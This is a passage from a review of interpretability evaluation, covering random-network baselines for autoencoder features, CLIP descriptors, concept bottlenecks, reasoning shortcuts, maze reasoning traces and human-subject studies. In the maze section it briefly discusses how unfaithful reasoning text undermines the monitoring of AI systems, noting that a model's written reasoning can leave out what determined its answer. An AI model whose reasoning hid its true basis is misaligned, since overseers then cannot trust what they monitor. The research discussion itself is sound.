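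- Coverage is how well the best single feature detects each property, averaged over all the properties.
- Reconstruction is how well one can recover the whole board from the features. If a feature was right at least 95% of the time about a piece being on a square in one set of games, the researchers used it to predict that piece in new games.

Both measures use the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best results were:

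| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on the right answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because useful concepts in language are rare and correspond to meaning, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. A simpler explanation is that the text of a game doesn't show where the pieces are. To determine whether there is a knight on f3 after twenty moves, a network has to combine the moves, and a random network is very unlikely to do that correctly. The word "papers", by contrast, appears in the input. If this explanation is correct, the random-network test is most informative for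 labels that describe something that doesn't appear directly in the input.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Karvonen and colleagues tested features against properties they had chosen, while Heap and colleagues accepted any label a language model generated, including labels for single words. Karvonen and colleagues also found that many features in the trained networks reflected uninteresting, surface-level properties of the input, so even if some features are learned, most may not be.

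Another way to find traces of learning is to look at how features depend on each other. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs, one on what goes into a block of a Pythia model and one on what comes out. They then measured

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j),

which is how much an output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly. If most of these values are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features, and a person has some hope of following the computation.

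More of the values were close to zero in trained models than in random ones. The difference was modest with ordinary SAEs and much larger with SAEs trained to keep these values small. Auto-interpretability scores were about the same for both kinds of SAE, so they did not reflect this improvement. The difference between trained and random models suggests that training gives networks a structure that random weights lack, and that SAEs can find some of it, but it doesn't show whether any label is right.

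### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues turned the test around. They kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
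- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate the features stay random, apart from a threshold, and the decoder learns.

They trained these SAEs on the activity of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and used the standard tests, including the auto-interpretability score, sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. In causal editing, they replace some of the feature values for one word with those for another. For example, they might copy values from "Tokyo" into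 "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The conclusion seems right, but the headline numbers make the restricted SAEs look better than they are, because the numbers don't all come from the same version. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a popular design, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activity that the SAE reproduces.

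| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across the paper's 30 comparisons on each measure, the ordinary SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing with one feature in 21, and at causal editing in 20.

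The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of being able to match a given true feature exactly, but a partial match could be enough to do well on these tests.

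In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes, so it isn't very surprising that these features get good labels. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7 on interpretability. That is still a lot for random patterns, though some of their meaning may come from what the network had learned, since they are patterns in a trained network's activity.

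Another weakness of probing and causal editing is that both involve selecting features. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 features, and some will correlate with positive sentiment by chance. For causal editing, researchers train a program to select which feature values to swap. The program can find useful combinations even when no single feature is meaningful, so a successful edit is weaker evidence for a feature's label than it seems.

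Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four designs of SAE on the data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They counted a true feature as found if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

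In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every data point, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. Since TopK recovered the features, the data must have contained the information needed to find them. The other designs reproduced the data fairly well using the wrong features.

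In the tests on real language models, TopK's restricted versions again came close to the ordinary one. The researchers take this to suggest that TopK's advantage on the artificial data was an artefact of that data. This doesn't follow, because if the standard tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, a near tie on them can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark whose features were correlated in more realistic ways.

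A better test would use a trained language model whose true features researchers already know. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built something close to this, a small language model that can use only a few neurons at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. They treated these neurons as the true features. Transcoders, which learn to imitate how a block of the network turns its input into its output, recovered the neurons better than SAEs did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. The model is tiny and was trained only on simple children's stories, so it isn't clear how far this result applies to ordinary language models.

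### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats results like these as symptoms of statistical problems that affect many kinds of explanation. It distinguishes four:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on chance, such as the choice of data or random starting weights. The uncorrected comparisons in the salmon study belong here.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A short label may simply be the wrong sort of description for some features.
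- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when researchers show that they can read a concept off a network's activity and then say that the network computes it.

High scores for random networks are mainly a problem of mismatch, because the score measures how well a label fits the text and people take it as evidence about learning. The paper's remedy is to make random networks a routine part of the statistics. Researchers choose a measure of success, apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculate

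p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test can take little computation, since researchers can often randomise one block or rotate the activity at one layer without retraining.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, with simple classifiers that predict from its internal activity whether a film review is positive. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and random layers preserve it.

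Such a test shows different things depending on which parts of the network are random. In an experiment with place names, researchers kept the trained embeddings of a Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Because both networks used the same embeddings, this comparison isolates what the trained layers add. If the embeddings had also been random, the difference would have included what the model had already learned about individual words.

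Non-identifiability is harder to fix. The paper gives the example of a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Someone could test the explanation that only A produces the output by setting B to 0, and the output would still be correct. But it would also be correct if they set A to 0 to test the explanation that only B produces it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

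Forcing one part to be 1 while the input is 0 does separate the explanations:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the network with a random one would not have shown which of the three explanations was right, because all three fit the ordinary behaviour perfectly and would beat a random network by the same margin. Labels such as "pale tail" and "in flight" have the same problem. The paper recommends that researchers who cannot rule out the alternatives report all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one their method happened to produce. More interventions can shorten the list, but in a large network with many backup routes, nobody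 knows in advance which ones will.

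## Tests that replace the concept words or scramble their meaning

Researchers use random networks to test whether an explanation depends on what a model has learned. They can also use a trained model but change the words, much as McDermott advised programmers to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034. If the model is just as accurate with meaningless words, its accuracy is no evidence that it uses the original words in the sense a reader would.

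### Random words in place of descriptions

OpenAI's CLIP model has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors, trained so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a waffle." for each possible class, then picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector.

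*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) added descriptions to the class names. The researchers asked GPT-3, an early large language model, which features help to distinguish each class in a photo, and used its answers in phrases such as "waffle, which has a round shape". Each class then had several phrases, and its score was their average similarity to the image,

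score = (1/n) Σ cos(v, t_d),

where v is the image's vector, n is the number of descriptions for the class, and t_d is the vector of the phrase with description d.

The descriptions made CLIP more accurate and also seemed to explain its decisions. If a photograph matched "a round shape" and "a grid pattern", those matches would be the reasons CLIP called it a waffle. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) still presents such descriptions as explanations.

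Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, had already given a good reason to doubt this. They noticed that some of GPT-3's descriptions were of things no photograph can show, such as "a sour and spicy smell", and that it had given "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish. They tried giving every class the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions. Then they replaced the descriptions with random words like "foot loud" and random characters like "jmhj, !J#m", and called the result WaffleCLIP. These were the average accuracies on eight sets of images:

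| Text compared with the image | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Class name | 57.34 |
| Class name and GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56 |
| Class name and the same random descriptions for every class | 58.16 |
| Class name and random words and characters | 58.57 |
| Class name and a broad category | 58.96 |
| Class name, broad category and random words and characters | 59.47 |
| All of these, with GPT-3's own descriptions | 60.21 |

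The random words did as well as the written descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions did slightly better, by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

The gain probably comes mostly from averaging. Suppose the vector of each phrase is an ideal vector for the class plus a quirk that depends on the wording. If the quirks of 30 phrases are independent, their average is typically 1/√30, or about 18%, as large as a single phrase's quirk. The added words don't need to mean anything, as long as they vary the phrase. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues used each class's best-matching description instead of the average, which also suggests that the gain came from averaging.

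The meaning of the added words can still matter. Broad categories, such as "food" for waffles, helped more than detailed descriptions because they resolve ambiguities. A "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete, and adding "animal" makes clear that it is the dog. On satellite images, adding the category "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. The best result also used GPT-3's descriptions, so the descriptions contributed something that random words did not, though Roth and colleagues doubt that their meaning fully explains this.

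### Taking away the class name

Every phrase in these experiments contained the class name, so a high similarity to "waffle, which has a round shape" might come entirely from the word "waffle". Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, removed the name and kept the descriptions. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. They conclude that the descriptions provide little visual evidence on their own. Most of the accuracy clearly depended on the class name, but their conclusion is a bit harsh, since 15.5% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

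Part of the problem is that GPT-3 wrote the descriptions without seeing the images. It described strawberries as red, but every strawberry in one of the test sets is a colourless line drawing. Gare and colleagues instead had CLIP score a large pool of descriptions against real training images, and kept the five best for each class. Choosing from GPT-3's own descriptions raised accuracy without class names to 19.4%, and choosing from a larger pool raised it to 23.8%.

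So some descriptions do help CLIP to recognise a class, but this doesn't show that CLIP responds to what they describe. If "heart-shaped" got a high score for anything red, it would still help to pick out photographs of strawberries. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that, in the phrases most similar to an image, the detailed descriptions usually didn't fit the image well.

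Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, used the class name in only one phrase per class, so that random strings could no longer help by varying it. They then chose descriptions that distinguish a class from those CLIP is most likely to confuse it with. For instance, "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" does not. On photographs of 200 bird species, five chosen descriptions per species gave an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 51.8% for the language model's lists of up to 13 descriptions. Well-chosen descriptions can therefore add information, although they added little in this test.

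### Random concepts in a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is meant to base its predictions on named concepts. It first scores concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", and then chooses a class from those scores alone. Someone who wants to know why it classified a bird as a particular species can look at the scores.

To train such a model, researchers need images with a label for every concept, which they rarely have. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model starts instead from a network f that somebody has already trained. Researchers leave f unchanged and add a projection π, which turns the network's internal activity into concept scores, and a simple classifier h:

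class = h(π(f(x))).

They train the projection on a separate collection of images with concept labels, or have another AI model label the task's own images.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, filled the projection with random numbers and trained only the classifier. As they increased the number of random scores, accuracy approached that of the original network. Models with real concept names did only slightly better than models with the same number of random scores.

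Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose everything useful in the network's activity comes down to two quantities, z₁ and z₂, and the random projection produces the scores

s₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂.

The classifier can undo this, because

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/3 and z₂ = (s₁ − 2s₂)/3.

It can then classify the image as the original network would have. If someone had named s₁ "yellow belly" and s₂ "black crown", the model would be just as accurate, and its explanations would sound sensible but be meaningless. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activity has only m independent dimensions, m random scores are almost always enough to recover it exactly. Real activity is messier, but it often has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons.

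To find out whether a score tracks the concept it is named after, researchers have to check it directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They measured how often the concept scores were right and how often the trained classifier chose the right class. They also replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The results, in percent, were:

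| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Class right, trained classifier | Class right, fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures from the task itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Pictures in a very different style | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
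| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could learn to compensate for wrong concept scores. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule, which could not compensate, did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though 85% of the concept scores were right. That percentage is probably high because each picture shows one object with one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a model that nearly always scores them as absent will usually be right.

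Random errors in the labels did little harm. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, pictures with a concept still get the label "present" 75% of the time and pictures without it only 25%, so the projection can learn the difference. Systematic errors are worse. If an AI model labels a picture "boat" whenever it contains water, a projection trained on those labels will detect water under the name "boat".

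The failures may be less severe on ordinary photographs, because the AI models that supplied the labels had learned mainly from natural images, and the test images were geometric shapes on a white background. The first row shows that named concepts can be faithful, since with correct labels on pictures from the task itself, every concept score was right and the fixed rule worked perfectly. But the trained classifier's accuracy alone would not distinguish this model from the one that scored 4% with the fixed rule.

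### Right answers from swapped concepts

The fixed rule exposed wrong concepts in that experiment because it put different combinations of shape, colour and texture into different classes. Other rules give the same answer for several combinations, so even a model that must follow the correct rule can get every answer right with the wrong concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this problem, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. It affects neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a logical rule derives the answer from them. Developers usually train these systems only on the final answers.

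Suppose the rule for a self-driving car is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", and the network has swapped the two names:

| Red light in the scene | Pedestrian in the scene | Correct action | Model's "red light" | Model's "pedestrian" | Model's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | go | no | no | go |
| yes | no | stop | no | yes | stop |
| no | yes | stop | yes | no | stop |
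| yes | yes | stop | yes | yes | stop |

The car always does the right thing, although both concepts are wrong whenever only one is present. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the explanation will be that the car stopped for a red light. More training data of the same kind won't help, because the table already covers every possible case.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then keep driving when there are pedestrians in the road.

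Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, distinguish output correctness from symbol correctness. A system that adds handwritten digits might misread a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still output the correct answer, 8. The same misreading would give a wrong answer if the rule were changed from addition to subtraction. A system can even get every output right while misreading every symbol. The rule "exclusive or" takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always get the right answer.

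The general result is fairly simple. Let f*(x) be the true concepts in an input x, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A network f gets every answer right if

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for every input. Now suppose that two different combinations of concepts, p and q, occur in the data and that β gives the same answer for both. Then a network that reports q whenever the truth is p, and is otherwise correct, also gets every answer right. Nobody can tell it from the correct network by looking at the answers, even with unlimited data and a perfect rule. In this case, the concepts are not identifiable.

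This argument assumes that the network can learn any assignment of concepts to inputs, and it shows only that a wrong assignment is possible. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases where standard training produced one, but they say it is hard to know how common this is in real applications.

Concepts are more ambiguous in some tasks than in others. In the driving example, three combinations of concepts lead to "stop" and one leads to "go". A network could report any of the three "stop" combinations for each one it sees and still answer correctly. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that get every answer right, but 26 of these mappings misidentify at least one combination. For adding digits, the right training data can remove the ambiguity. If the network assigns the same value to every 3, training it on a pair of 3s with the answer 6 forces that value to be 3.

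Marconato and colleagues list four things that affect the problem: the rule, the training data, the assignments that the network is able to learn, and the training objective. Researchers can change any of these. The driving example shows how much it can help:

- Suppose the network also has to learn the ambulance's rule, under which it stops only for pedestrians during an emergency. A red light alone now leads to a different pair of answers from a pedestrian alone, so the network can't swap them. This leaves 4 of the 27 assignments, which differ only in whether the network reports a red light when there is a pedestrian.
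- Suppose instead that each concept score can depend on only one of the two things in the scene. This leaves two assignments, the correct one and the swap.
- With both changes, only the correct assignment is left.

The most obvious remedy is to label some of the concepts directly, but labels are expensive. Marconato and colleagues also describe systems that indicate uncertainty when several assignments fit. One way to detect this uncertainty is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. They consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that don't need many labels.

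### Reasoning text from the wrong problem

Many language models write out what looks like reasoning before they answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who read a lot into phrases such as "aha" or "let me think" are showing "Rorschach-test-like behavior". The researchers tested whether such text has to fit the problem to help the model.

They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning text came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

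g + h,

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The text listed every cell that A* considered or finished exploring, so a program could check each step for mistakes.

Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write the matching A* search text before each solution. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the texts between mazes, so each maze kept its correct solution but came with the search text from another maze. Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each model solved. Wilson and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two types can have them.

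| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, no text | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, matching text | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, shuffled text | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, matching text | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, shuffled text | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on shuffled text never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, but they usually solved more mazes than models trained on matching text. Retraining the random-walls models from different starting weights gave the same pattern.

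It isn't clear why the shuffled text helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text has to be consistent rather than correct. As they shuffled a larger share of the texts, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Models trained on matching text may instead rely on it, and so give a wrong answer when it contains a mistake, while models trained on shuffled text learn to ignore it. Two results fit this second explanation. When the model trained on Wilson mazes with matching text solved a Wilson maze, its search was valid 97.7% of the time. Across all the test mazes, more than a third of its texts contained a formatting error, compared with a tenth for the model trained on shuffled text.

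Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their solutions, could also weaken the connection between text and answer. The model trained on random walls with matching text improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that type, but the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These very small models do one task and write in a rigid format, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models. The researchers' own test on a larger model gave a different result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written in English. On depth-first mazes, it solved 99.3% after training on matching text, 78.2% after training on solutions alone, and 76.6% after training on shuffled text. Shuffled text was worse than solutions alone on four of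 the five types of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but the two sets of results agree only in that the model can solve many mazes after writing an invalid search. In the larger model, matching text clearly helped, while shuffled text no longer did.

Training on flawed text can help ordinary language models too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can work better than fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by people. This mismatch is much weaker, though, because the text is still about the right problem and many of its steps may be correct.

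Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found evidence that the content of reasoning text matters in ordinary models. They had 25 models answer the same mathematics questions many times and compared shorter and longer answers that followed the same plan. For most of the reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Where longer answers did better, the extra text tended to include checks of the work, while elaboration alone made no difference. In another experiment, they gave models reasoning text with all the numbers hidden. More detailed text improved accuracy, but filler of the same length did not.

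Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that reasoning text can help without being meaningful. They argue that people should not rely on it to monitor AI systems for safety until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation. Wang and Reid's results show that the content of the text can affect the answer, which is part of what such monitoring needs. But a model can use a check it has written down and still leave out something else that determined its answer.

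## Experiments on people who read machine explanations

To find out whether people can do anything with an explanation that they find meaningful, researchers need tasks that people can fail.

### Spotting the odd word out

An early task of this kind comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which studied topic models. These programs find groups of related words, called topics, in a large collection of documents. A topic model gives every word a probability in each topic and describes each document as a mixture of topics, but it doesn't name the topics. People usually look at a topic's most probable words, see a theme in them, and assume the model has found that theme.

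Chang and colleagues tested this assumption with a task they called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people who see dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow pick "apple". With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder,

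score = (1/S) Σ 1[iₛ = ω],

where S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s picks, and ω is the intruder. Eight people did each task, and guessing would score about 0.17.

The top words of one topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Anyone who named this topic "legislation" would have had to overlook one of its most typical words.

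In a second task, people read the title and opening sentences of a document and tried to pick the intruder among four topics. The other three were the main topics the model had assigned to the document. Picking the intruder scored 0. Picking another topic scored the logarithm of the ratio between the intruder's share of the document and the chosen topic's share. If the intruder made up 1% of the document and someone picked a topic that made up 20%, they scored ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. People's choices closely matched the model's topics for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is about a dance, but not for "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

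Word intrusion mostly tests whether an English speaker thinks a topic's words belong together, and someone can pass it without knowing what the model does with the topic. The second task comes closer to testing understanding, because people have to predict how the model will describe a document. In both tasks, models that better predicted the words of new documents often had topics that people found harder to read.

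### Picking the image that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a prediction task for GoogLeNet, the network with the neuron that seemed to respond to dogs' heads. They tested feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. A typical trial went like this:

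1. The person sees some images that activate the feature map strongly and some that hardly activate it.
2. They see two new photographs, one that activates it strongly and one that doesn't.
3. They pick the photograph that they think activates it strongly, and say how confident they are.

Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the feature map, and little more often than chance when there were no examples. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster.

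In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. This makes sense if the task depends mainly on noticing what a set of pictures has in common.

The high scores show that examples can help people predict what a network will respond to. But Borowski and colleagues chose new photographs from the two extremes of activation, because they wanted to measure the best people could do. People would probably do worse on photographs in between, as GPT-5.6-Terra did on Gu and colleagues' hard pairs. Participants also didn't have to say what the feature map represents.

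### A control without useful examples

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people could pass this kind of test by elimination. In one of their examples, the images that hardly activate a neuron make it clear that the neuron doesn't detect corn. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, a person can choose the other without knowing what the neuron does respond to.

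To check this, they kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Viewers can learn almost nothing from these about what activates the neuron, so anyone who relied only on the strongly activating images should now have been right half the time.

They ran this control on two vision models that Zimmermann and two colleagues had compared in 2023. Sixty-two people did it for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32:

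| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with the original examples (%) | 83 | 80 |
| Correct with uninformative examples (%) | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Difference (points) | 23.0 | 26.4 |

In both cases, people did significantly better than chance with uninformative examples. The original scores had made ResNet-50 look more interpretable than ViT-B/32, but when Colin and colleagues subtracted what people could achieve without useful examples, ViT-B/32 scored higher.

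This reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that people get a share k of the trials right because they understand the strongly activating images, and that on the rest they do as well as in the control, with accuracy b. Their total accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)b, so

k = (p − b)/(1 − b).

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control is therefore a good reason to distrust the old ranking but a weaker reason to believe the new one.

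Elimination is partly legitimate, because someone who knows that corn doesn't activate a neuron can use this to predict a few new cases. But they can't say what the neuron represents, which is what a label is meant to describe.

### Where a feature fires and what it represents

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two separate tests. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks. The responses covered six vision models. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

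The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it was active.

The first test was about where a feature is active. People saw a new photograph and clicked on the place where they expected the feature. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ is the share with a lower value than the average, the score is

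- 0.5 × p / p_μ, if the clicked value is below average
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

For example, if the average is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel that is higher than 91% of them scores 0.85, and a click on one that is higher than 35% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but with these figures random clicks would average 0.4. People are also unlikely to click at random. Someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object might do quite well, even though the instructions warned that the feature might be elsewhere.

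In the second test, people wrote a short description of what the feature represents and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure plausibility as the similarity between the description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. They measured agreement by using a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
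| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Models whose features were active in small, definite areas were easier for people to read. This is probably because a small area narrows down what the feature could be about, whereas people have to guess what the parts of a large area have in common.

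Colin and colleagues studied only six models, too few to support their conclusion that a model's capability is unrelated to its interpretability. For two of the three abilities they examined, classifying images and dividing them into labelled regions, the correlations with interpretability ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but all were negative, as they would be if there were a trade-off like the one Chang and colleagues found in topic models.

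### Confidence, agreement and correctness

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. Their confidence was only 0.07 points higher than for ViT-B, so this doesn't show that they were especially overconfident about DINOv2. But they felt about equally sure of themselves with the easiest model and one of the hardest, so how well they felt they understood a model would have been a poor basis for choosing one.

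People who look at the same nine photographs can easily arrive at the same wrong description, so their agreement doesn't show that the description is correct. The same was true of agreement among Rorschach coders.

The plausibility score is meant to cover correctness, but one of the six models under test assigns it. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Colin and colleagues got similar results with six other models as the judge. A bigger problem is that the score measures only how well a description fits the photographs that activate the feature, and several descriptions can fit the same photographs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly measure whether a description captures the feature, and say that nobody currently has a reliable way to check a free-form description against one of these models.

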